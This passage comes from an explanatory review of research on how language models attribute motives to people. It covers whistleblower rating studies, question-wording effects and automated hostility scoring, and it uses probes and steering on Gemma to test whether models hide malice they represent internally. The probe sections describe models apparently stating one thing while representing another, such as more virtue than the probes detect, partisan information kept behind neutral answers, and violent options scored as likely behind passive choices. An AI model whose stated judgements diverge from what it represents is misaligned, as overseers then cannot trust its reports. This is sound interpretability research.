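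The full test had 400 templates from ten areas of life and about 140,000 prompts, which varied gender, nationality, race and religion. In some prompts, one person succeeded or failed alone. In others, two people did the same task, or an observer explained someone else's result. Raj and colleagues ran the test on Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

The models' explanations changed with the person's identity, and Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. Their detailed results only partly fit this pattern. In the stories about one person, Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women got more credit than men from those groups, and both White and Black men got little. The models often blamed Germans, French people and Japanese people for their own failures. Many of the differences were also small. Several of the charts for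 these stories have axes that reach only 0.06 to 0.23 either side of zero, although d can range from −1 to 1. The models also differed from each other, with Aya relying mostly on difficulty and luck, and the two larger models mostly on effort.

The observer's explanation also swayed the models, especially when the person had failed. This is another reason to keep the user's explanation out of the adviser's prompt.

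Failing to qualify for a maths competition harms nobody else, so this study measures credit and blame, not hostility, but its design would be easy to adapt to test for hostility. If a model rates the missing name as more hostile when Priya is responsible than when Peter is, nothing in the story justifies the difference, and the researcher can show this without knowing what either of them intended.

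### Question wording and answer order

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models judge whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative, and changed only the way of answering:

| How the models answered | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| One of two neutral letters, K or L | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" Yes or no | 23.2% |
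| "Is this headline negative?" Yes or no | 59.3% |

The last two results differ so much because the models tended to answer "no" to both questions. Such a model would look charitable if a researcher asked whether Priya left the name off on purpose, and suspicious if the researcher asked whether it was an accident. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the problem is easy to check for. A researcher can ask both questions, reverse the order of the options in half the prompts, and repeat the test in different words. In the billing-fraud study, for example, the statement that the doctor "wanted to harm others" became a statement that his aim was to hurt other people.

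### Free answers and who marks them

A rating question names a motive that the model might not have raised by itself, just as the word "mean" may have suggested one to the Brazilian four-year-olds. The researcher should therefore also ask the model in a separate conversation why Priya did it, and let it answer freely. Someone then has to score the answers for hostility, and language models may be able to help.

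*Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models score people's answers to the questionnaire (AIHQ). Two trained raters had already scored answers from 85 adults with traumatic brain injury and 85 without. Lyu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo and Flan-T5-Large on half of the participants' answers and tested them on the other half. The table shows how well the models' scores correlated with the human raters' average, and how well the two raters agreed with each other.

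| Marker | Hostility | Aggression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, after training | .934 | .962 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, before training | .840 | .889 |
| Flan-T5-Large, after training | .874 | .925 |
| Flan-T5-Large, before training | .476 | .825 |
| The two human raters with each other | .879 | .929 |

The trained GPT-3.5-Turbo's apparent lead over the human raters is overstated, because an average of two raters' marks contains less random error than one rater's marks and is therefore easier to correlate with. The result is still good, and the model also reproduced the difference between the groups. Both the model and the human raters gave an average hostility score of 1.90 for people with a brain injury and 1.71 for the others.

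The models did worse on answers from about 145 students in an earlier study. For aggression in the ambiguous stories, the trained GPT-3.5-Turbo correlated at only .54 with the human raters, who correlated at .78 with each other. Lyu and colleagues suggest that answers to ambiguous stories leave more room for interpretation. That explains why the raters agreed with each other less than usual, but the model agreed with them much less still.

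None of this measures the models' own bias. Even a model that marks perfectly could be either suspicious or charitable in its own readings of the stories. To give "she did it to humiliate me" a high hostility score, it only has to understand the answer.

A marker can also be biased. In the billing-fraud project, a Claude model sorted people's open-ended answers about a whistleblower into types of motive. Its percentages correlated at .91 with the original researchers', but in an early version it found a sense of duty in 51 to 78 per cent of answers, depending on the condition, while the researchers had found it in 33 to 46 per cent. A comparison between people and models is fair only if the same marker scores both sets of answers without knowing which came from people.

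### Calculating the expected rating

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the prompt stops just before the rating, a researcher can read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 instead of having the model pick one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 40 per cent to 1, 24 per cent to 2, 8 per cent each to 3 and 4, and nothing to 5 or 6. These add up to 80 per cent, and the other 20 per cent goes to text that isn't a rating, such as the word "I". Dividing each figure by 0.8 makes the digits add up to 100 per cent, with 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent on the first four. The expected rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these shares:

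(1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.3) + (3 × 0.1) + (4 × 0.1) = 1.8.

If the model gave only its most likely digit, the answer would be 1. It would also be 1 for a second story in which the digits 1 to 4 get 40, 8, 16 and 16 per cent, even though the expected rating there is 2.1. The expected rating picks up small differences that a single answer misses. But a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 6 gets the same expected rating, 3.5, as one that splits it evenly between 3 and 4, so researchers should look at the spread as well as the average.

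The total probability on the digits, 80 per cent in the example, shows whether the model is giving a rating at all. The billing-fraud researchers discarded any rating where this total was below 20 per cent. This check helped with Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. In the version of the story where the doctor told the authorities in order to protect patients, the model put no probability on a digit in any of the 600 prompts.

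Companies don't always give researchers access to these probabilities. For four Claude models, the same researchers collected one digit per prompt and averaged the digits over many prompts, which estimates the same quantity with more noise. Repeated sampling also suits models that reason before they answer, because their reasoning can lead to a different rating each time.

### Why a base model needs a different prompt

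An assistant model usually responds to "Answer with a single number from 1 to 6 and nothing else" with a number. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may continue a survey instruction with another instruction. The researcher has to write the prompt so that a rating is the likely continuation.

For the base version of Gemma, the billing-fraud researchers removed the instruction and inserted four statements with ratings from an unrelated survey. One statement, that the sun rises in the east, was rated 6, and another, that cars are usually made of paper, was rated 1. The prompt then ended with "Rating (1-6):" and a space. The model processes the space and the digit as separate tokens, so if the prompt had ended at the colon, the most likely next token would have been a space.

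The method worked fairly well in a check before the main study. The base model put 73 to 91 per cent of its probability on digits. It rated the statement that the doctor was a physician 5.48 and the statement that he was a fish 2.30. The assistant rated them 4.90 and 1.00, respectively.

But a model can learn more than the format from examples. One of the four examples had a rating of 2 for the claim that a neighbour lent his ladder to annoy the family. A base model might learn from this to give accusations of malice low ratings, and those ratings are what the test is meant to measure. The assistant never saw the examples, so any difference between the two models could come from the prompt instead of the training. It would be better to use examples that don't involve motives, and to give them to the assistant as well in some of the runs.

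### When the probabilities and the answers disagree

Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, compared the answers models gave with the probabilities they assigned to other answers. They tested six models on a questionnaire with ten everyday conflicts, which psychologists had based on interviews with offenders and other people in Canada. Each prompt told the model to answer as a person of a certain race, age and US county, for a total of 1,080 prompts per model.

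When the models chose from ten responses, ranging from ignoring the other person to hitting him, they consistently chose the most passive ones. Their open-ended answers were mostly polite and non-violent. Myers and Gao then calculated how likely each of five models was to produce prewritten pacifist, non-violent and violent responses. They used Llama 3.1-8B in place of GPT-4o-mini, whose probabilities they couldn't get. The violent response was the most likely of the three in 13 per cent of cases for Llama 3.1-8B, 31 per cent for Mixtral-8x22B, 51 per cent for Mistral-7B, and 36 and 77 per cent for two DeepSeek models.

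Myers and Gao have weak evidence for their conclusion that the models camouflage violent tendencies, because a sentence's probability depends on its length and how common its wording is, as well as on what it proposes. All three responses may also be very unlikely, so a model that would almost never write "I'd punch him" might still rank it above a stilted sentence about walking away. Myers and Gao averaged over several paraphrases of each response, which reduces the influence of any one phrase but doesn't solve the problem. Ratings are safer in this respect, because the digits are equally short and their total probability shows whether the model would answer with a digit at all.

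The study also shows that text similarity is a poor measure of hostility in free answers. Myers and Gao used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. GPT-4o-mini's answers were mostly polite, but they scored higher for similarity to the violent responses (51.7) than to the pacifist ones (49.3). They scored 53.9 for similarity to the non-violent responses.

This questionnaire asks what the respondent would do after a provocation, not why the other person provoked them. A model could classify an insult as clearly deliberate and still recommend walking away.

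### An anchored score

People and models use rating scales differently. Some respondents avoid the ends of the scale and others use all of it, so a 2 from one may mean the same as a 3 from another. The accidental and intentional versions of a story can serve as fixed points, or anchors:

anchored score = (ambiguous − accidental) / (intentional − accidental).

A score of 0 means that the respondent rates the ambiguous stories like accidents, and a score of 1 means that the respondent rates them like deliberate insults. In an invented example, a model's average ratings are 2.0 for the ambiguous stories, 1.2 for the accidental ones and 5.2 for the intentional ones, so its score is 0.8 / 4.0 = 0.20. A human group with averages of 2.6, 1.5 and 4.8 scores 1.1 / 3.3 = 0.33. The model in this example is therefore more charitable than the people.

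Researchers can also calculate anchored scores from real AIHQ data. In Lyu and colleagues' test group, the human raters' averages for people without a brain injury were 1.69 on ambiguous stories, 1.11 on accidental ones and 2.35 on intentional ones, which gives a score of 0.47. For people with a brain injury, the averages were 1.97, 1.29 and 2.42, which gives 0.60. The score also depends on the question. The averages that Combs and colleagues reported for their 322 students give about 0.58 for hostility and 0.43 for blame, although the students and stories were the same. Anchored scores are comparable only when the stories and questions match.

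The anchors correct for one kind of difference between respondents, which is how they use the rating scale. If a respondent's rating equals a + b × (the hostility they perceive), then a is their starting point and b is how far they stretch the scale. Subtracting the accidental rating removes a, and dividing by the difference between the two anchor ratings removes b. The result shows where the ambiguous stories fall between the two anchors.

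However, general suspicion can look the same as a high starting point. Adding 1.2 to each of the human group's ratings raises the averages to 3.8, 2.7 and 6.0. The score is still 0.33, but the new group rates plain accidents as more hostile than the original group rates ambiguous slights.

Reluctance to call anything hostile causes the opposite problem. If the invented model rated the intentional stories 2.8 instead of 5.2, its score would rise from 0.20 to 0.50. It would seem more suspicious than people even though it rated every kind of story lower than they did. This could easily happen because developers train assistants to be polite about others. Anyone who reports an anchored score should therefore report the three averages too.

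The score also becomes unreliable when the anchors are close together. The billing-fraud researchers used a similar score, with short texts stating a motive or its opposite as anchors. The anchors were 2.32 to 2.71 points apart for the Gemma assistant but only 0.45 to 0.50 for the base model. An error of 0.1 in a rating therefore moves the assistant's score by about 0.04 and the base model's by at least 0.2. The base model met the researchers' minimum gap of 0.3 points, but they still judged its comparison with the assistant uninformative.

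## What models say and represent about a whistleblower's motives

Two studies from autumn 2026, including the billing-fraud study from the last section, compared the motives that people and language models attribute to a whistleblower. Both found the models more charitable than people, which seems to count against the idea that models inherit a hostile view of people from human writing. But post-training may have only taught the models to leave hostile readings out of their answers. The billing-fraud study tested this possibility by searching a model's internal activity for signs that it attributed more malice to the whistleblower than its ratings showed.

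### A doctor reports a colleague

Both studies took their main story from earlier German research on whistleblowers. In it, the reader is a doctor at a hospital whose colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for services that patients never received. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In one of the four endings Bauer tells nobody, and in the others Bauer tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. No ending gives Bauer's reasons.

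Respondents rate 12 statements about what Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements cover each of four motives:

- duty, such as wanting to do the right thing
- concern for others, such as wanting to help
- self-interest, such as wanting to gain an advantage
- intent to harm, which means wanting to harm others, humiliate them or make them look bad

Agreeing with the statements about intent to harm is a hostile attribution. As with most ambiguous stories, there is no true motive to check the answers against. Research on real whistleblowers doesn't settle the matter either. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) describes the evidence that moral concerns are whistleblowers' main motive as mixed.

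### Five models and two groups of people

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave the story to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered 200 times per ending, as simulated Germans of different ages and genders. Wu and Dreher compared these answers with published answers from 125 people who read a version in which the fraud was a recent event in their own team, and from 742 who read a version in which they had heard of it later. The models answered both versions.

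On average across the four endings, the models rated intent to harm 1.07 points lower than people did and self-interest 0.91 points lower. They rated concern for others 1.13 points higher and duty 0.70 points higher. The table gives the average intent-to-harm ratings for the version that the 125 people read.

| Respondents | Bauer tells nobody | Compliance department | Authorities | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
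| People | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o | 1.61 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 2.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.84 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.67 |

When Bauer goes to the compliance department, the gap between people and models means little, because both disagreed that Bauer wanted to harm anyone. The models just disagreed more strongly. The gap is widest when Bauer goes to the newspaper, which is also where people are least sure that Bauer meant well. Their average answer there falls between "rather disagree" and "rather agree".

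The models differ from people in more than how they use the scale. When Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent, people's ratings of intent to harm rose by 0.66 points, while their ratings of concern for others stayed the same. Perhaps they thought Bauer was protecting Dr Schmitt by staying silent. Reporting raised all five models' ratings of concern for others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while their ratings of intent to harm changed little or inconsistently.

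Gemini and gpt-oss rated the silent Bauer less charitably than people did, putting Bauer's self-interest at 4.78 and 4.64, well above people's 3.80. The other three models rated it lower than people did.

Depending on the model, between 45 and 71 per cent of answers gave the highest rating, 6, to all three statements about duty. Gemini gave these ratings every time Bauer told the compliance department or the authorities. The models couldn't rate duty any higher, so the true gap in duty could be larger than the measured one.

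Such bunching also makes it hard to see how one of a model's ratings varies with another. People who saw more hostility in Bauer tended to think worse of Bauer's character, but this link was weaker in four of the five models. Perceived hostility may affect the models' character ratings less, or their hostility ratings may vary too little to show a link. Wu and Dreher advise caution for this reason. They also hadn't registered their analyses in advance.

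### Newer models and free answers

Xiaoyan Wu and Fan Shi followed this up in November with the billing-fraud study, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They tested Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

In the earlier study, a model rated all 12 motives and 16 character traits in one reply, so a good first impression of Bauer could have influenced every rating. Wu and Shi put each statement in a separate prompt and found much the same pattern. Gemma rated intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on the ending. When Bauer reported the fraud, the Claude models rated intent to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did and concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher.

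Wu and Shi also compared people's free answers with Gemma's, using a similar story about an insurance employee, Stephan, who learns that colleagues have misled customers. In the German research, 201 people had written why they thought Stephan acted as he did. Wu and Shi gave Gemma an English translation of the story, and it completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending. The Claude marker from the last section sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

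Gemma also completed the sentence after reading two altered stories. One mentioned that Stephan had a grudge against the colleagues, and the other that he had moved an armchair in his flat. The table shows the percentage of answers that named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

| Ending | People | Gemma | Gemma, with armchair | Gemma, with grudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan tells nobody | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
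| Compliance department | 11.8 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Regulator | 9.3 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Newspaper | 16.3 | 1 | 7 | 93 |

Answer length could account for part of the difference between people and Gemma. Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, and Gemma's completions averaged about 1.0 of the four motives, compared with 1.5 for people's answers. But length can't explain why malice appeared in about one in nine of people's answers and only one in 400 of Gemma's completions.

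The free answers give much less support to the finding about virtue. Gemma named duty in 35 per cent of completions when Stephan went to the compliance department or the regulator, while people named it in 72 to 74 per cent of answers. For the compliance department, Gemma named concern for others more often than people did (87 against 49 per cent), but for the regulator it did so less often (19 against 54 per cent). These shares are also unstable. The sentence about the armchair raised Gemma's mentions of duty from 35 to 72 per cent for the compliance department and cut them to 9 per cent for the regulator.

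The grudge had a very large effect. Gemma evidently can attribute malice, and does so readily, perhaps too readily, once the story supplies a reason. When Stephan told nobody, his silence protected the colleagues he resented, yet 69 per cent of completions named a wish to harm them. Gemma may have inferred that he was saving the information for later. Wu and Shi didn't give the grudge version to people, so we can't tell whether people would have reacted as strongly. A model could expect little malice by default and still give too much weight to a hint of it.

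### How a probe detects a motive

A model might represent a motive internally without reporting it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes a likely case in politics. Tam used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe was good at telling Republican tweets from Democratic ones, yet the assistant gave neutral responses to 84 prompts, many about disputed issues such as abortion. Tam had previously made the same assistant write more partisan text by changing its internal activity along the direction the probe found, so the partisan information was still usable.

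Gaps between what models represent and what they say also occur on less sensitive subjects. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested how well Llama 3.1 8B identifies the capabilities a request calls for. Probes on the model were correct 94 per cent of the time, but its own answers were correct only 68 per cent of the time.

To look for hidden malice, Wu and Shi trained one probe for each of the four motives. As Gemma processes a text, each of its 48 layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every word or piece of a word. A probe gives each of these numbers a weight and adds them up:

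s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the activations, rescaled to be comparable, and the w's and b are numbers chosen during training. A high s means the probe detects the motive.

Training requires texts whose motives are known. Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events with help from a language model and gave each event four versions that differed only in the stated motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the upstairs tenant keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, Tom believes people should follow rules, worries about the dog being alone all day, wants the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. Three volunteers checked the texts, and 98 per cent of their judgements matched the intended motive.

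The procedure then had four steps:

1. Put each text into the same survey prompt as the story about Bauer, and record the activations at the point where Gemma is about to give its rating.
2. For each motive, find the weights that best separate the texts with that motive from the rest. To stop the malice probe from merely reacting to hostile words, include texts that deny a hostile motive.
3. Test the probe on events left out of its training, and use only the layers where it does well.
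4. Apply the probe to the story about Bauer.

The probe's output and Gemma's rating are in different units, so Wu and Shi converted both to anchored scores like those in the last section. Texts that state the motive score 1, and texts that state a contrasting motive score 0. Wu and Shi contrasted intent to harm with duty, and self-interest with concern for others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe for intent to harm gives −4 for dutiful texts, 4 for malicious texts and 0.8 for Bauer. Bauer is 4.8 points above the dutiful texts, and the malicious texts are 8 points above them, so the internal reading is 4.8 / 8 = 0.6. If Gemma's average ratings are 1.1 for the dutiful texts, 3.6 for the malicious texts and 1.1 for Bauer, the expressed rating is 0 / 2.5 = 0. Gemma would then represent Bauer as more than halfway from dutiful to malicious, but rate Bauer the same as the dutiful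 texts.

Wu and Shi measured the expressed rating as the average of the six possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. These probabilities can contain information that the model's final answer leaves out. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model answered "yes" to every question, but its probabilities for "yes" and "no" still separated valid from invalid cases fairly well. Comparing a probe only with the final answers would have wrongly suggested that the information never reached the output.

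### Little sign of hidden malice, but more virtue than the probes detect

Wu and Shi registered their hypotheses in advance and tested them on two endings, the compliance department and the authorities.

| Motive | Compliance: internal | Compliance: expressed | Authorities: internal | Authorities: expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
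| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Gemma's internal and expressed readings of intent to harm and self-interest were both low, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma is not suppressing a hostile reading, because it represents little malice in the first place. This also held for the newspaper ending, where people saw the most hostility, with an internal reading of 0.53 and an expressed rating of 0.46.

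The conclusion about intent to harm is less secure than it looks. The estimated differences in the two main endings are −0.12 (95 per cent interval −0.12 to 0.06) and −0.15 (−0.15 to 0.06), so each lies at the very bottom of its interval. Wu and Shi calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 70 events at random, and nearly every resample gave a higher figure than the original data. Another standard method, which corrects for such a shift, would give intervals of roughly −0.30 to −0.12 and −0.36 to −0.15, both of which exclude zero.

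These differences are about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the six-point scale. Across all the endings, Gemma rated intent to harm 0.70 points lower than people did. The study therefore found no large amount of hidden malice, but it doesn't rule out a small amount.

The results for virtue are clearer. Gemma's expressed ratings of duty and concern for others were well above the internal readings in both endings. Its duty ratings exceeded 1, which means that Gemma rated the claim that Bauer acted from duty higher than the same claim about people whose sense of duty the text made explicit. The probe did distinguish unstated from stated duty, as the internal reading rose from 0.42–0.69 to 0.84–0.92 when Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Bauer acted from professional duty.

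Wu and Shi trained a separate probe for each of four motives, and for Bauer the probes detected mainly duty. His readings for self-interest and concern for others were both near 0. Although these motives are opposites, separate probes allow for Bauer to resemble neither a self-interested person nor one concerned for others.

Gemma reports more virtue than it represents, perhaps because its ratings partly reflect whether Bauer did the right thing, and not only what Bauer wanted. The result for the silent Bauer fits this guess. Gemma reported less duty in that case (−0.28) than the probe detected (0.10), as expected if disapproval of the silence lowered the rating. Wu and Shi's measurements can't show where in the model the difference arises.

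### Would the probes have found hidden malice?

The probe could have found no malice in Bauer only because it can't detect malice. To test this, Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, and the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A subtler cue, which gave Bauer a reason to resent Schmitt without saying that this was the motive, raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the expressed rating by 0.20. The probe can therefore detect both stated and implied malice.

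Gemma's ratings were sometimes lower than the probe's readings would suggest. When the story stated that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the expressed rating ranged from 0.52 to 1.02 across the endings. In at least one ending, then, Gemma rated the malice only about halfway up the scale, even though the story stated it and the probe detected it. Gemma seems to have underreported open malice in that case, which shows that its ratings can understate what its activations represent. This doesn't show that Gemma hides suspicions about unclear motives.

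The self-interest probe did much worse. When the story explicitly included Bauer's hope of advancing his career, the probe read only 0.57 to 0.68, while Gemma's rating rose above 1. Adding a sentence about Bauer and Schmitt competing for a job raised Gemma's rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. Gemma had clearly processed the rivalry, but the probe did not detect it. The finding that Gemma represents no more self-interest in Bauer than it expresses is therefore weak.

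### Changing the activations to change the ratings

A probe shows that activations contain information about a motive, but a model may contain information that it never uses. To see whether the activations affect the ratings, Wu and Shi changed them directly, which researchers call steering. Just before Gemma gave its rating, they altered the activations in layer 33:

new activations = old activations + α × (average for the motive − average for its opposite)

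Both averages come from the training texts. With α = 1, the change equals the difference between the averages for, for example, malicious and dutiful texts. Before steering, Gemma rated intent to harm 0.70 points and self-interest 0.89 points lower than people did, and duty 0.37 points and concern for others 0.53 points higher. Wu and Shi steered intent to harm and self-interest up, and duty and concern for others down.

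Ratings for intent to harm and self-interest rose smoothly and reached the human level at α = 0.88 and α = 0.92, respectively. The rating for concern for others fell to the human level much earlier, at α = 0.27. The rating for duty hardly changed until α = 0.8, then dropped steeply and passed the human level at about α = 0.90. By then, the rating for concern for others was 0.81 points below people's.

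Changing Gemma's activations can therefore raise its low ratings of malice, but steering also affected its ratings of other motives. Steering toward intent to harm brought the rating of self-interest almost to the human level and, surprisingly, raised concern for others even further above people's ratings. Steering away from either good motive lowered the ratings of both bad ones. The directions seem to capture something broader than a single motive, and no single change reproduced people's ratings of all four. Changing the activations by nearly the full difference between malicious and dutiful texts also raised the rating of intent to harm by only 0.70 points, although Gemma's ratings of the texts themselves differ by more than 2.3 points.

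Yu and colleagues used a more selective method to steer models' judgements of responsibility and blame. Before using the direction for one factor, such as whether a character acted intentionally, they removed the part it shared with the directions for other factors, such as whether the character foresaw the outcome. The same step might help separate malice from selfishness.

Wu and Shi first tried to steer Gemma using the malice probe's weights as the direction, but small changes had almost no effect and large ones stopped Gemma from giving a number. They then used the differences between averages described above. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma's ratings depend on activations that differ between malicious and dutiful texts, but not that they depend on the particular pattern the probe detects.

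### How far the results reach

Unlike the stories about the silent colleague and the friend who never turns up for lunch, the whistleblowing story suggests a good reason for the act, because Bauer exposes fraud. The act also harms Dr Schmitt, who has done wrong, rather than the reader. A model could therefore interpret Bauer's motives charitably and still be suspicious of the friend's.

Models can also judge people harshly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a test in which a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and someone says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. Claude and GPT-4o, like people, rated this speaker as unfair and unintelligent, and Claude mostly gave the lowest possible score. The test didn't measure opinions of the speaker's motives.

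Models may be generous mainly to people who do what society approves of, such as reporting fraud. Gemma's low opinion of the silent Bauer also fits this explanation. Models may also favour victims. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think someone more moral because they have been wronged, was stronger in models than in people. A good test would keep Wu and Shi's method but use stories in which the act itself hurts someone and has no obvious justification.

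The evidence about internal readings comes from one model, Gemma, with 12 billion parameters. Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so Wu and Shi couldn't apply probes to them. The Claude models' ratings resemble Gemma's but could have a different cause, such as suppressed malice. Wu and Shi also couldn't determine whether the charitable profile comes from pretraining or post-training, because their comparison with Gemma's base model was uninformative.

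Wu and Shi's probes look for a weighted sum of activations, so they could miss suspicion if Gemma represents it in a more complicated form. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives three reasons why such a probe may find nothing: the signal is too weak, the training examples are too few, or the information has a curved structure that a weighted sum can't capture. The probes were also trained on texts that state the motive, whereas a reader of the Bauer story has to guess it. The resentment cue suggests that the malice probe can still work when the motive is unstated, at least if the story contains a hint.

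The texts may also be too similar to one another. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) warns that a probe trained and tested on examples from one language model may do worse on other text. Wu and Shi used a language model to help write their events, although they also tested the probes on the hospital story. Yu and colleagues ran a stricter test, training probes on seven types of story and testing them on an eighth. The probes could still detect some of the factors behind blame, which suggests that the approach isn't limited to Gemma or to whistleblowers.

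### Models as judges and as stand-ins for people

Organisations already use language models to handle reports of wrongdoing. *Not Your Typical Government Tipline* (2026) describes a system, developed with the US Environmental Protection Agency, that filters citizens' tips and sends them to the right department. The system raised the share of correctly routed tips from 31.8 to 82.4 per cent. It doesn't have to judge why someone sent a tip, but a model that helps settle a workplace dispute might have to judge why someone complained. If that model resembles Gemma, it will rarely suggest that the person had a grudge unless someone mentions one. That protects honest whistleblowers from unfounded suspicion, but it also makes spiteful complaints easier to miss.

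But a model's opinion of someone may not determine what it recommends. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a habit such as heavy drinking. Models and people held that patient about equally responsible for the habit, with average scores of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random. A researcher would have to test a model's decisions as well as its ratings to learn whether a charitable view of Bauer would help Bauer.

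Developers who want a model's ratings to match people's would need different remedies for malice and virtue. They could correct the inflated virtue ratings at the output, such as by calibrating them against human answers. If Gemma represents little malice, the same approach would only make it report malice that it doesn't represent. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) also distinguishes a wrong judgement from one that the model expresses wrongly. But matching people's ratings makes sense only if a model has to predict what people think.

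The charitable profile is plainly a fault when researchers use models in place of human participants to predict how people would respond. The models in Wu and Dreher's study ranked the four endings much as people did when they judged Bauer's moral character, with correlations of .90 to .95 for the version that the 125 people read. But they understated how much more hostility people saw in a doctor who went to a newspaper instead of the compliance department, which is something a hospital might want to know about its staff. People's ratings of intent to harm differed by 1.70 points between these endings, while the models' differed by 0.23 (DeepSeek-V3) to 1.32 (Llama 3.1 8B). A researcher who checked only the judgements of moral character would have missed this and thought the models good substitutes. Wu and Dreher recommend that researchers also compare the levels and spread of the ratings,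 how the ratings relate to one another, and how they change when the story does.

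## How models explain ambiguous events told by one side

The whistleblower studies gave models a neutral account of what Dr Bauer did. Assistants more often get their account from someone affected by the behaviour, such as an employee whose manager has turned cold. The manager isn't there to explain, and the employee chooses which facts to mention and may already suspect the worst. If the assistant then attributes malice to the manager, it may have a hostile prior about people, or it may just be agreeing with the user.

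### What counts as negative in MentalLoom

Fong and colleagues tested how eight open-weight models explain unclear behaviour towards the user. Their test, MentalLoom, has 604 stories, most 25 to 50 words long. Every story had to allow both a kind and an unkind reading of another person's attitude to the narrator. In one, Alex hands the narrator two concert tickets, asks whether the narrator wants to come on Saturday, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. In some runs, the user first mentioned symptoms of depression or social anxiety.

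The models listed as many plausible explanations as they could, and another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, sorted them. The table shows percentages of all explanations.

| User mentions | Negative | Positive | Negative towards the user | Positive towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.5 | 17.6 | 9.7 | 18.2 |
| Depression | 38.9 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 20.7 |
| Social anxiety | 33.6 | 18.4 | 8.9 | 21.3 |

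Almost a third of the explanations were negative even without a disclosure, but the rubric counts any distress or misfortune as negative, so "She felt overwhelmed" counts even though it excuses her. Only 9.7 per cent of explanations were negative towards the user. These include rejection and low opinions as well as hostility, so the share of hostile attributions was lower than that, though Fong and colleagues don't give an exact figure.

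Mentioning depression raised the share of negative explanations by 8.4 percentage points, but slightly fewer explanations were negative towards the user. The models may have been describing the other person as worried or sad more often. For example, "He noticed you seemed low and was worried" would count as negative overall, because worry is distress, but as positive towards the user, because it shows care. So these results give no sign that models become more suspicious of other people when a user is depressed.

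The 9.7 per cent doesn't show a bias either. Fong and colleagues didn't give the task to people for comparison, and a thorough list of explanations should include an unkind one when the story allows it.

### Asking again and again

The user then returned to the same event three times without adding any facts, saying first that they kept replaying it, then that they still felt unsettled, and finally that they needed a clear answer. Each time, the user asked for an explanation in a few sentences. The table gives the eight models' average percentages for users who disclosed no symptoms.

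| Request | Possible | Likely | Highly certain | Negative towards the user | Positive towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of explanations | 93.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 18.2 |
| "I keep replaying this" | 53.6 | 44.6 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| "I still feel unsettled" | 73.6 | 24.5 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 29.9 |
| "I need a clear answer" | 60.7 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 37.3 |

Fong and colleagues conclude that models express more certainty as the conversation goes on. Most of the change, however, came when the user switched from asking for a list to asking for an opinion, and the rubric rates items in a list of possibilities as merely possible. Over the three requests for an opinion, the share of "likely" explanations fell and then partly recovered. High certainty did rise between the first and last of these requests, but nearly all of the increase came from two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron-3-Super.

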